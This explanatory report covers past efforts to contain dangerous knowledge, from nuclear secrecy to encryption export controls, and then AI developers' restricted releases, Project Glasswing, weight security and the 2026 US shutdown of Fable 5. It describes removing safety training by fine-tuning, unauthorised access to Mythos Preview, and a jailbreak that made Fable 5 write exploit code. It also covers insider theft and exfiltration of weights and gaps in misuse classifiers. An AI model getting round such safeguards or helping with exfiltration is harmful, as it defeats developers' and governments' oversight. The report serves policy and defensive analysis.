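The domain took effect within a day, but many victims had already lost their files. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that WannaCry had locked 34 English hospital trusts out of their devices and that the health service had cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. Another 21 trusts had machines that contacted the domain but did not lock. Some of these machines may have been infected after Hutchins registered the domain, and others may have contacted it during security work. The trusts could have protected themselves earlier by installing a patch or managing their firewalls.

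Hutchins warned that anyone could remove the check and release WannaCry again. Sophos' *The WannaCry hangover* counted more than 12,000 modified variants in circulation by 2019, and all 2,725 that the company examined could get around the check. Nearly all of them had a broken payload, so they spread without locking files. The original check still matters because, as Sophos points out, the harmful versions could become active again if the domain registrations lapsed.

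The Mozi botnet spreads among routers and other household devices. Each infected device stores a copy of the program and a list of other infected devices, so there is no single domain to seize. In late 2023 someone sent out an update that removed the infection and installed a harmless program in its place. *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, reported that there were still about 12,500 infected devices a day nearly two years later. Earlier research had found between 10,000 and 20,000 a day in 2019 and about 17,000 in 2022, so much of the network had survived or grown back without anyone running it.

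### The hydrogen bomb article

Governments have tried to contain knowledge as well as code, and have guarded few things more closely than the design of nuclear weapons. Under the United States Atomic Energy Act, all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, or about the production of material for them, is Restricted Data unless officials have declassified it. Goodale (1979), in *'Born Classified'*, explained that this is unusual because the government doesn't have to show that anyone leaked a document or even that it ever classified the information. A citizen who works out a weapon design from library books may have produced Restricted Data.

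In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland and the editors wanted to show that nuclear secrecy gave the public a false sense of security. The government sued, and in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) the federal district court in Wisconsin stopped publication. The court only had to restrain one publisher, which was easy to identify.

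Judge Robert Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build a hydrogen bomb sooner. As an example, he described French physicists in the late 1930s who left a basic step out of their equation for a nuclear chain reaction, which other physicists didn't notice for about a year. He wrote that "time itself may be very important" even if other countries would eventually get the hydrogen bomb. He didn't think the article would let anyone build one in a basement, because a hydrogen bomb needs a large industry and skilled scientists.

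The magazine's lawyers soon found that the government had already released the secret by mistake. Two reports on hydrogen bombs had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos Scientific Library for several years. Officials removed them after discovering the error. That June, in his second ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Warren kept the ban in place. He couldn't tell whether any foreign scientist had read the reports, and he held that an accidental release did not put them in the public domain.

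By then the lawsuit had drawn in people with no interest in building a bomb. *Wrestling with Leviathan*, the magazine's own account, describes nuclear "hobbyists" who set out to prove that the information was not really secret. One of them, the programmer Charles Hansen, explained what he had worked out in a letter. A newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed it in full on 16 September, and the Justice Department dropped the case the next day, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. The ban had lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*, and The Progressive published the article that November. Wellerstein notes in *From classified to commonplace* that the same secret later appeared in children's textbooks.

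### Why so few countries have the bomb

The ban's failure did not lead many more countries to build hydrogen bombs. Five countries had them in 1979, and since then only India and North Korea have claimed to test one. Nuclear weapons in general have also spread less than people feared. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

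Secrecy about design can't explain much of this. In the Nth Country Experiment of 1964, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, hired young physicists and asked them to design a nuclear weapon using only public information and a computer (Wellerstein 2012, *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*). They produced a credible design within three years. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents, the experiment concluded that a government with limited resources could do the same.

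The physicists had a design for a bomb but not the fissile material, highly enriched uranium or plutonium, needed to build one. An analysis on the website of the American broadcaster PBS calls producing this material, not designing the bomb, the major obstacle. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation*, written for the United States Congress, says that every uranium enrichment method then in use required complex and expensive facilities. These facilities take years to build and are hard to hide, and international inspectors can check what goes in and out of them.

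Libya bought uranium enrichment equipment from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which also supplied a nuclear bomb design. When Libya gave up its weapons programme in 2003, it had the design but no fissile material for a bomb.

Khan's career also shows that knowledge of how to make the scarce material was more worth protecting than the design of the bomb. In the 1970s he took designs for uranium centrifuges from a company in the Netherlands, and these helped Pakistan enrich its own uranium. Along with the control of uranium, alliances and treaties did a lot to keep the number of nuclear states low. Germany and Japan, for example, have the skill and industry to build a nuclear weapon but have chosen not to.

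### Encryption as a munition

Strong encryption needed no rare material, and many people had a good reason to want it. In the early 1990s the United States classed it as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. The government wanted its intelligence agencies to keep reading foreign messages. It used the American software industry as a chokepoint because that industry supplied much of the world's software.

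Exporters could get approval fairly easily for programs with 40-bit keys. Such a key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for computers of the time to try them all. Many companies therefore sold a strong version at home and a weak one abroad. In 1995 a French student used spare computer time at research institutions to break a message encrypted by the export version of Netscape, the leading web browser, in about eight days.

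Anyone who wanted stronger encryption could already get it. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann had released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Investigators spent three years considering whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition, and prosecutors closed the case in 1996 without charging him. The rules restricted software files but not printed books, so MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. Volunteers in Europe later rebuilt a newer version legally by scanning more than 6,000 printed pages.

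Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the government in 1992 whether he could publish an encryption program he had written. Officials told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued. A federal judge ruled in his favour on free-speech grounds, and a panel of appeals judges agreed in 1999. The appeals court withdrew that decision so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. Before they did, the government relaxed its rules, so the courts never settled the question for the whole country.

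The new rules, issued in January 2000, let companies export ordinary consumer products with keys of any length after a technical review. Authors could publish source code online if they notified the government. By then, businesses needed strong encryption for online shopping and banking, and foreign companies were selling it. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The old rules were costing American companies sales and no longer kept the technology from anyone who looked for it.

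The controls still had an effect, because most people use whatever security comes with their software. For most of the 1990s, millions of people outside the United States had weak encryption, even though they had given intelligence agencies no reason to watch them. Some of the harm outlasted the policy, because many websites continued to support export-grade encryption. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could trick modern browsers into using it.

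### The influenza papers

In 2011 two teams of virologists altered H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but often kills those it does infect. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka the other in Wisconsin. Both produced viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for people in influenza research. The teams wanted to know whether H5N1 could start a human pandemic and which changes health officials should watch for in birds. They sent their papers to the journals Science and Nature.

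That December an American advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board couldn't order this, so it relied on the editors, who held the papers back, and on the scientists, whose research the United States government had funded. In January 2012 leading influenza researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

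The board's supporters argued that the methods could help someone start a pandemic and that few people needed them. Opponents replied that officials who monitor bird flu needed the details, and that other scientists had to be able to check the results. Both sides could accept letting only approved researchers see the full papers. But nobody had a system for deciding who qualified or for sending them the papers securely, and setting one up across many countries would have taken a long time.

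Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The advisory board changed its mind in March, after seeing revised versions and hearing new evidence. It approved Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by twelve votes to six. The Dutch government insisted that Fouchier get an export licence before sending his paper to Science, and then granted one. Both papers appeared by the end of June.

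The restriction ended after about half a year because the people in charge decided that openness was worth the risk, not because anyone leaked the methods, so the episode is weak evidence that such knowledge can't be contained. But Fouchier had already described his results at a conference, and reviewers and officials had seen the papers, so a longer restriction would have depended on a growing number of people keeping quiet.

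### The number that everyone copied

In February 2007 a member of an online forum found a key that helped unlock the encryption on high-definition film discs. The 32-character key was short enough to write on a hand. In April the industry body that licensed the encryption began sending legal notices to websites that displayed the key. To limit its spread, the body relied on search engines and large websites, which remove material after such notices to avoid being sued.

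On 1 May the news site Digg removed posts that contained the key. Its users kept reposting it until it filled the front page. That evening the site's founder, Kevin Rose, gave in and published the key himself. A Google search that afternoon had found about 9,400 pages with the key. By the next morning it found nearly 300,000, about 30 times as many. People also printed the key on T-shirts and set it to music.

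This is called the Streisand effect, after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose 2003 lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the photograph famous. Search counts are rough, and some growth might have happened without the notices. But the key had been public for eleven weeks before the dispute at Digg and had reached fewer than 10,000 pages. Most of the people who copied it in May probably had no plans to copy a film. They copied it because they objected to the attempt to ban a number.

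The industry replaced the compromised key on new discs, but programmers had found the new key by late May, about when the first of those discs reached the shops.

### Which barriers lasted

One explanation for this mixed record is that containment lasts when few people have the knowledge, few people want it, and it is useless without a scarce physical input. The table compares the attempts to contain knowledge on these three points. It omits the worms because they can spread without anyone wanting them.

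| What people tried to contain | Scarce physical input | Holders at the start | Who wanted it | How long the barrier held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The means to build a nuclear weapon | Fissile material | A few governments | A small number of governments | Since 1945, with nine nuclear states today |
| The hydrogen bomb article | None to publish it, a great deal to use it | One magazine, weapons scientists and some hobbyists | Few builders, but many people opposed to secrecy | Just over six months |
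| Strong encryption | None | Mathematicians and programmers in many countries | Businesses, activists, criminals and ordinary users | Hardly at all for determined users, until 2000 for many products |
| The H5N1 methods | A specialised laboratory | Two teams, reviewers and officials | Influenza researchers, and possibly a few attackers | About six months |
| The disc key | None | Members of a public forum | People who copied films, then hundreds of thousands of protesters | About two weeks |

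Fissile material meets all three conditions, and its control has lasted by far the longest. Encryption and the disc key meet none of them and spread despite the law. The other cases fit this pattern less well.

The hydrogen bomb article is a difficult case for containment because the people who spread the secret could not use it themselves. Very few governments wanted to build a hydrogen bomb, but publishing its principles took only one hobbyist and one newspaper. Uranium controls could prevent people from using the knowledge but not from printing it. The number of people who want to publish therefore matters as much as the number who want to build, and a court case can quickly make more people want to publish.

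The influenza methods had few holders and required a good laboratory, so under the rule a restriction could have lasted, but political support ran out. Similarly, the US government relaxed its controls on encryption once they had become too costly for American business. A restriction needs continued support, which is harder to find when it also blocks research or trade.

WannaCry is an opposite exception. Its code needed no rare material and reached computers worldwide, yet one domain name has kept the original version harmless since 2017. This worked because WannaCry's creators gave up after releasing only a few more versions. Conficker's creators kept adapting, and the defenders' advantage shrank within weeks. How long a barrier lasts depends partly on whether anybody is trying to get past it, which is hard to know in advance.

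Five cases can't prove a general rule, and famous failures are easier to find than secrets that held. One secret that held is known only because its owners revealed it. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, invented public-key encryption, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. Much of the internet's security now depends on it. GCHQ kept the invention secret until it revealed it in 1997. But academics in the United States found the same methods independently and published them in 1976 and 1977, so within about four years of GCHQ's main breakthrough, its secrecy no longer kept the method from anyone.

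### Where AI differs

Every additional bomb needs more fissile material, so someone who steals a bomb design still has most of the work to do. A leading AI model also needs a scarce physical input, an enormous number of advanced chips, but only once, for training. Someone who steals the trained weights avoids most of the work. Controlling chips can therefore limit who trains a new model much better than it limits who uses an existing one.

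AI is also more like encryption than plutonium in how many people want it. Hardly any private citizen has a use for fissile material, so strict control inconveniences few people. Hospitals, companies and students all want capable AI, and a broad restriction would quickly face the kind of commercial pressure that ended the encryption controls.

Their size makes model weights harder to spread than the disc key. Protesters could share the key easily because it fitted in a single line of text, while the weights of Kimi K3 take up about a hundred billion times as much space. Nobody can print them on a shirt or scan them from a book, and few people have the storage and bandwidth to share them in protest. Large hosting sites therefore matter more for weights than search engines did for the key. This advantage doesn't extend to training techniques.

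Delay may also be worth more for AI than for nuclear weapons. A 1950s hydrogen bomb is still devastating, so a delay of a few months matters little unless a war happens in that time. An AI model can lose its lead within a year, so a head start of a few months is more valuable. But defenders cannot fix everything in that time. Microsoft could remove the flaw that WannaCry exploited with a single patch, but no patch protects people against a persuasive fraud or a newly designed pathogen.

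Hosted access also lets AI developers serve approved customers without releasing the model's weights. The journals had no similar option in 2012 and could only print the influenza methods or withhold them.

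## How do developers limit who can use or steal a dangerous model?

AI developers tried delaying releases before they settled on hosted access. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue a short prompt for several convincing paragraphs. The company worried that people would use it to produce fake news and spam, so it first published only a version about one twelfth as large. It released bigger versions in May and August and the full model in November, a process it called a staged release. Meanwhile, it shared the full model with a few university groups, who studied how people might misuse it and how to recognise its output.

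Other people could build the model OpenAI was withholding. On 22 August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, published a full-size replica of GPT-2. They worked from OpenAI's published description and used about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing. Their version came out six months after OpenAI's announcement and almost eleven weeks before OpenAI released the original. In November, OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have helped, or GPT-2 may have been too weak to do much harm.

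A staged release ends with the weights in public, so it can only delay public access to them. In 2020, OpenAI instead kept GPT-3's weights private and offered access through an API. Toby Shevlane, a researcher in AI governance, argued for this approach in general in 2022 and called it "structured access". Shevlane argued that developers have an option between publishing a model and withholding it, which is to let people use it through an interface that stops them from altering or copying it.

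### What each restriction blocks

A restricted release starts with withholding the model's weights, so that outsiders can't copy them and remove the safeguards themselves. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200. Withholding the weights doesn't stop a customer from asking the hosted model for help with an attack. Some developers also let customers fine-tune hosted models, and researchers have removed safeguards that way too, although the developer then has a chance to notice and close the account.

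A developer can give access to a small group of vetted users before anyone else. This keeps out opportunists, but also many people with good reasons to use the model, such as the volunteers who maintain free software. Approving a company also means trusting its employees and contractors, most of whom the developer will never meet.

As more customers get access to a model, the developer can no longer know them all and has to verify their identities. These checks make it harder for a banned user to return under another name. They do little to stop a first-time offender or someone who borrows an approved colleague's account.

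Developers monitor what approved users do with the model. They train classifiers, smaller models that read requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous. This is difficult in cybersecurity because an attacker and a defender may send the same request to find flaws in a piece of software. Many companies also don't want an AI developer to store their source code. In September 2026 Anthropic introduced a system that automatically monitors for misuse without retaining customers' data, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*.

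A classifier also has to run on all the traffic. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran its classifiers against biological weapons on customer traffic but missed the platforms where contractors rate its models. About 50,000 people had access through those platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

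If a developer notices abuse, it can revoke the user's access. Revoking access stops further use, but the user keeps everything the model has already produced, including any working attack code and any outputs collected to train a rival model.

In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic (2026) described cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026. All of them involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which are on general sale, and none involved Mythos, its restricted family. This fits the idea that restriction keeps ordinary criminals out, though Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects.

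Developers sometimes hold a model back until its safeguards are ready. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to the company's next model because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company also limited its employees' use of the model while it strengthened its monitoring.

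### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The largest test of restricted release so far began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. The company said the model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It said such abilities would soon spread, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely" (quoted in Willison, 2026), and it wanted to give the software industry time to prepare.

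Anthropic therefore gave selected organisations access to the model under a programme called Project Glasswing. The partners named in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* include Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

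On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would admit about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet the company's security requirements before joining. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. A private company was deciding which hospitals and power suppliers would get better protection first. Toh and Jain would give such decisions to independent public bodies, though they accept that developers can act faster.

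Later that month Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards restrict particular uses instead of particular users by passing some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic released Mythos 5 at the same time, but only to vetted partners. A United States order soon interrupted access to both models. A later version, Mythos 5.1, also remained limited to "a small set of vetted organizations", according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

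### How far ahead was Mythos Preview?

Restricting a model makes little difference if attackers can get equally good help elsewhere. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and found it a step up from earlier models, especially in simulated multi-stage attacks (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). The research group Epoch AI then collected all the public evidence it could find.

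Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates an attacker's first step, finding a flaw such as a place where a program can write outside its allotted memory, from the second, working out how to use that flaw to take control. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which test the second step, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

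If the old trend had continued, the best models would have reached the same level around November 2026, or between July 2026 and May 2027 at the extremes. Anthropic made a similar forecast in June, when it expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262 percent more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but they were also spending far more on the search. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found one more flaw, of low severity. Its clearer advantages were that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws mattered.

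If earlier models could already find many of the same flaws, restricting Mythos Preview kept less from attackers than Anthropic's announcement implied. The restriction would still have kept them from using the model to turn those flaws into attacks, a skill for which the evidence of a jump over earlier models is much stronger.

### An uninvited group

In one case, the restriction on users failed almost immediately. On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using Mythos Preview without permission since its release. The members met in a private online channel devoted to unreleased AI models. According to Fortune (2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from what an earlier leak had revealed about Anthropic's habits. The group gave Bloomberg a live demonstration and screenshots.

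The group had not used the model for cyberattacks, and Anthropic found no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's systems, The Next Web reported. There is no sign that anyone copied the weights, so Anthropic could still cut the group off. The group still had access, though, when the story appeared two weeks after the launch. A spy agency that got in the same way would have hidden its access, but these members were hobbyists who demonstrated theirs to a journalist.

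### Could defenders use the head start?

Large companies seem to have made good use of it. By early June, the original partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. According to Anthropic, the security company Palo Alto Networks included more than five times as many patches as usual in one release, and Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. Outsiders cannot check most of these reports from Anthropic and its partners because, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*, flaws that companies like Microsoft find and quietly fix in their own software don't appear in any public count.

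Flaws in open-source software are easier to track because Anthropic publishes running totals. It scans the software with Mythos Preview and other Claude models and reports flaws to each project's maintainers. Openwall (2026) recorded the May figures, and the November figures are from Anthropic's dashboard (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
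| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Maintainers patched about three flaws a day over these months, while Anthropic reported about 21 a day. At the maintainers' pace, clearing the backlog would take almost four years, even if Anthropic reported no new flaws. The comparison is approximate, because Anthropic later removed duplicates from its totals and maintainers may decide that some flaws aren't worth fixing.

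The security company VulnCheck arrived at a worse figure. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (Garrity, 2026) counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the detailed ledger that Anthropic publishes alongside its totals. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers without a recorded fix. By this count, maintainers had fixed about 4 percent of the flaws they had received.

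The ledger probably understates the fixes. Garrity found only 15 new ones in it between September and November, while the total on Anthropic's dashboard rose from 421 to 629 over roughly the same period. Anthropic reveals the details of a flaw only after a waiting period, so recent patches may not be in the ledger yet. By either count, most of the reported flaws remain open. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objects that outsiders have to take too much on trust.

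Human labour limits how quickly possible flaws can be checked, both at the outside firms Anthropic pays and among open-source maintainers. Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by November, but the firms had reviewed only 6,376, of which about 94 percent were real. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the free scans Anthropic then began offering to open-source projects that sign up. VulnCheck complains that this moves the work of checking from Anthropic to the maintainers. Of 34 published reports that curl received from the service, its maintainers rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine.

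Maintainers also consider fewer of the flaws serious than the model does. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Claude rated 91.5 percent of a set of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 percent of the same set that way. So the backlog is less dangerous than its size suggests, but somebody still has to read every report to find the serious ones.

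Waiting also has risks. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched before Anthropic reported them, which means somebody else had found them independently, as an attacker can. After a fix comes out, users still have to install it. The English hospitals whose computers WannaCry locked in 2017 had not installed a patch that was already available. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, and a model that is good at writing exploits helps them use that information faster.

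Attackers have made little visible use of these flaws so far. VulnCheck tracked 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. Garrity takes this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but we would also expect so few to be exploited if defenders had fixed the important flaws in time.

In Commey's model, exclusive access gives defenders an advantage only if they finish their work before attackers find a substitute. Seven months after the launch, about when the old trend would have caught up with Mythos Preview, the large companies may have been close to finishing for their most important products. The open-source projects were not, as they often depend on a few volunteers, and a free model doesn't give those volunteers more time. Anthropic acknowledged in June that the bottleneck had moved to checking and patching,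 and said it would shift its support there.

### Keeping the weights from thieves

These controls all sit between the user and the model, so a thief who takes the weights avoids them. In 2024, the research institute RAND proposed five security levels for protecting weights. Each level describes the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop, with a rough estimate of the people, time and money behind the attack.

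| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people for several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading spy agencies | 100 people for a year, up to $10 million |
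| SL5 | The top-priority operations of those agencies | 1,000 people for years, up to $1 billion |

The scale is useful because how secure a developer is depends on who is attacking. A developer at SL3 might keep out criminal gangs and still lose its weights to a government. RAND thought in 2024 that reaching SL5 would take years and need help from national security agencies.

AI may also make these security levels harder to maintain. RAND measured attackers by their staff and budgets, but a model that can write exploits lets a small team do work that once needed a larger one. Ten people with a stolen or open-weight model of this kind might match a much larger group, so more attackers could breach a developer with SL3 security.

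Developers disclose more about the level of security they aim for than about the level they meet. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced protections called ASL-3, partly to prevent theft of its weights. They covered criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but not highly skilled insiders or states that specifically target the company, so they aimed lower than SL4. The third version of Anthropic's safety policy, from early 2026, went further. It requires protection against insiders, recommends that the whole industry guard against all insiders, including the chief executive, and refers to SL4 by name, as the blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. This reference does not show that Anthropic has reached SL4.

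Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also used RAND's scale. It recommended that the field adopt SL2 once a model could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, SL3 once a model could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 once a model could automate that research.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Protection against theft was one part of the assessment. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The low scores reflect vague commitments, and a customer or government reading these policies would struggle to tell which attackers a developer can stop. A company may still protect its weights better than its written policy indicates.

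Anthropic has disclosed that it found errors in its own security processes while developing Mythos Preview. It judged them acceptable for that model but not for more capable ones. By November 2026 it had fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues and set up restricted computing clusters for sensitive models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The number is hard to interpret because an issue could be anything from an outdated password to a way to reach the model's weights.

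### Insiders and working copies

Insiders are difficult to stop because they need some access to do their jobs, and the risk of theft grows with the number of people who can reach the weights. Suppose, for illustration, that each of these people has a one in a thousand chance of trying to steal the weights in a given year, perhaps because of money, blackmail or a foreign government. The chance that at least one of them tries is about 5 percent a year with 50 people and 63 percent with 1,000.

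Requiring two people to approve any access to the weights helps a great deal in the group of 50, where the chance that at least two people turn against the developer in the same year is about 0.1 percent. Among 1,000 people, the chance is 26 percent, although the two would also have to find each other and cooperate. Reducing the number of people with access therefore does more than requiring another approval while many people keep access. Reducing access also slows research, because engineers who build and repair a model often need to work with it directly.

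Weights are also harder to protect when they are on many machines. They can't be locked in a vault for years like nuclear material, because they are useful to a business only while computers are running them. A popular model needs many working copies to answer its customers, and a developer that sells through other companies' cloud services may have copies in data centres it doesn't own. Encryption can protect a stored file, but chips need the decrypted weights to answer a question, so security also depends on the hardware and everyone who maintains it. Some newer chips can keep data encrypted until it is inside the processor, but this protection is still developing and has had flaws.

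Developers can slow the theft of a model's weights by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold them. This is practical because the weights are a large file, while answers to customers are mostly text and take up little space. At one megabyte a second, a file the size of Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would take 18 days to copy out, and somebody might notice in that time. At 100 megabytes a second, it would take a little over four hours. The limit has to leave room for legitimate traffic, so it must rise as the service grows, and it doesn't stop an insider from carrying the weights out on a hard drive.

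Developers could reduce all these risks by keeping a dangerous model in one building with a handful of staff, which would suit a model with 50 approved users. But Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber capabilities to defend themselves, and serving that many users will take far more machines and more staff.

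## What happened when the United States cut off two AI models in June 2026?

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had heavy safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Project Glasswing partners could use it, for defensive work. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and nobody had objected.

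A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on releases of this kind. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) describes a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. Officials had until 1 August to design the framework, so it didn't exist yet when Fable 5 came out.

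Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud suppliers, soon found a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards). Amazon told Anthropic. Then on Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding with White House officials on a call about something else, according to Fortune (2026). At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

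Accounts of that Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of an unspecified national security threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to the models, anywhere in the world. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, although he cited laws on exporting civilian technology that a hostile military's intelligence services could use.

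The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including foreign engineers at Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone. By about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter, users had lost access to Fable 5. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed online.

The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka points out that Anthropic could have cut off far fewer people if it had collected its users' nationalities, which it doesn't do for privacy reasons. But people can lie about their nationality, so to be confident it was complying, Anthropic would probably have had to check the identity documents of an enormous number of users.

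### How access came back

Anthropic and the government then negotiated every day for two weeks. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that on 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, use Mythos 5 again. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too, but Fable 5 remained unavailable.

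Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour Amazon reported. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre inside the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards before and after the change. On 30 June, after 18 days, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

Lutnick attached conditions to lifting the restrictions. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on procedures for releasing these models and future ones, and to report malicious use. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke these promises or if circumstances changed.

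### How serious was the jailbreak?

The technique got Fable 5 to identify several flaws in software and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had repeated the work with other models. Several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models it tried, even its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos-class models.

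Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed far out of proportion.

The government's version came mainly from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Fortune, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). Sacks considered the jailbreak serious, describing it as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted in Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Reviewers at the National Security Agency were also worried about the safeguards (Baran, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*,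 2026).

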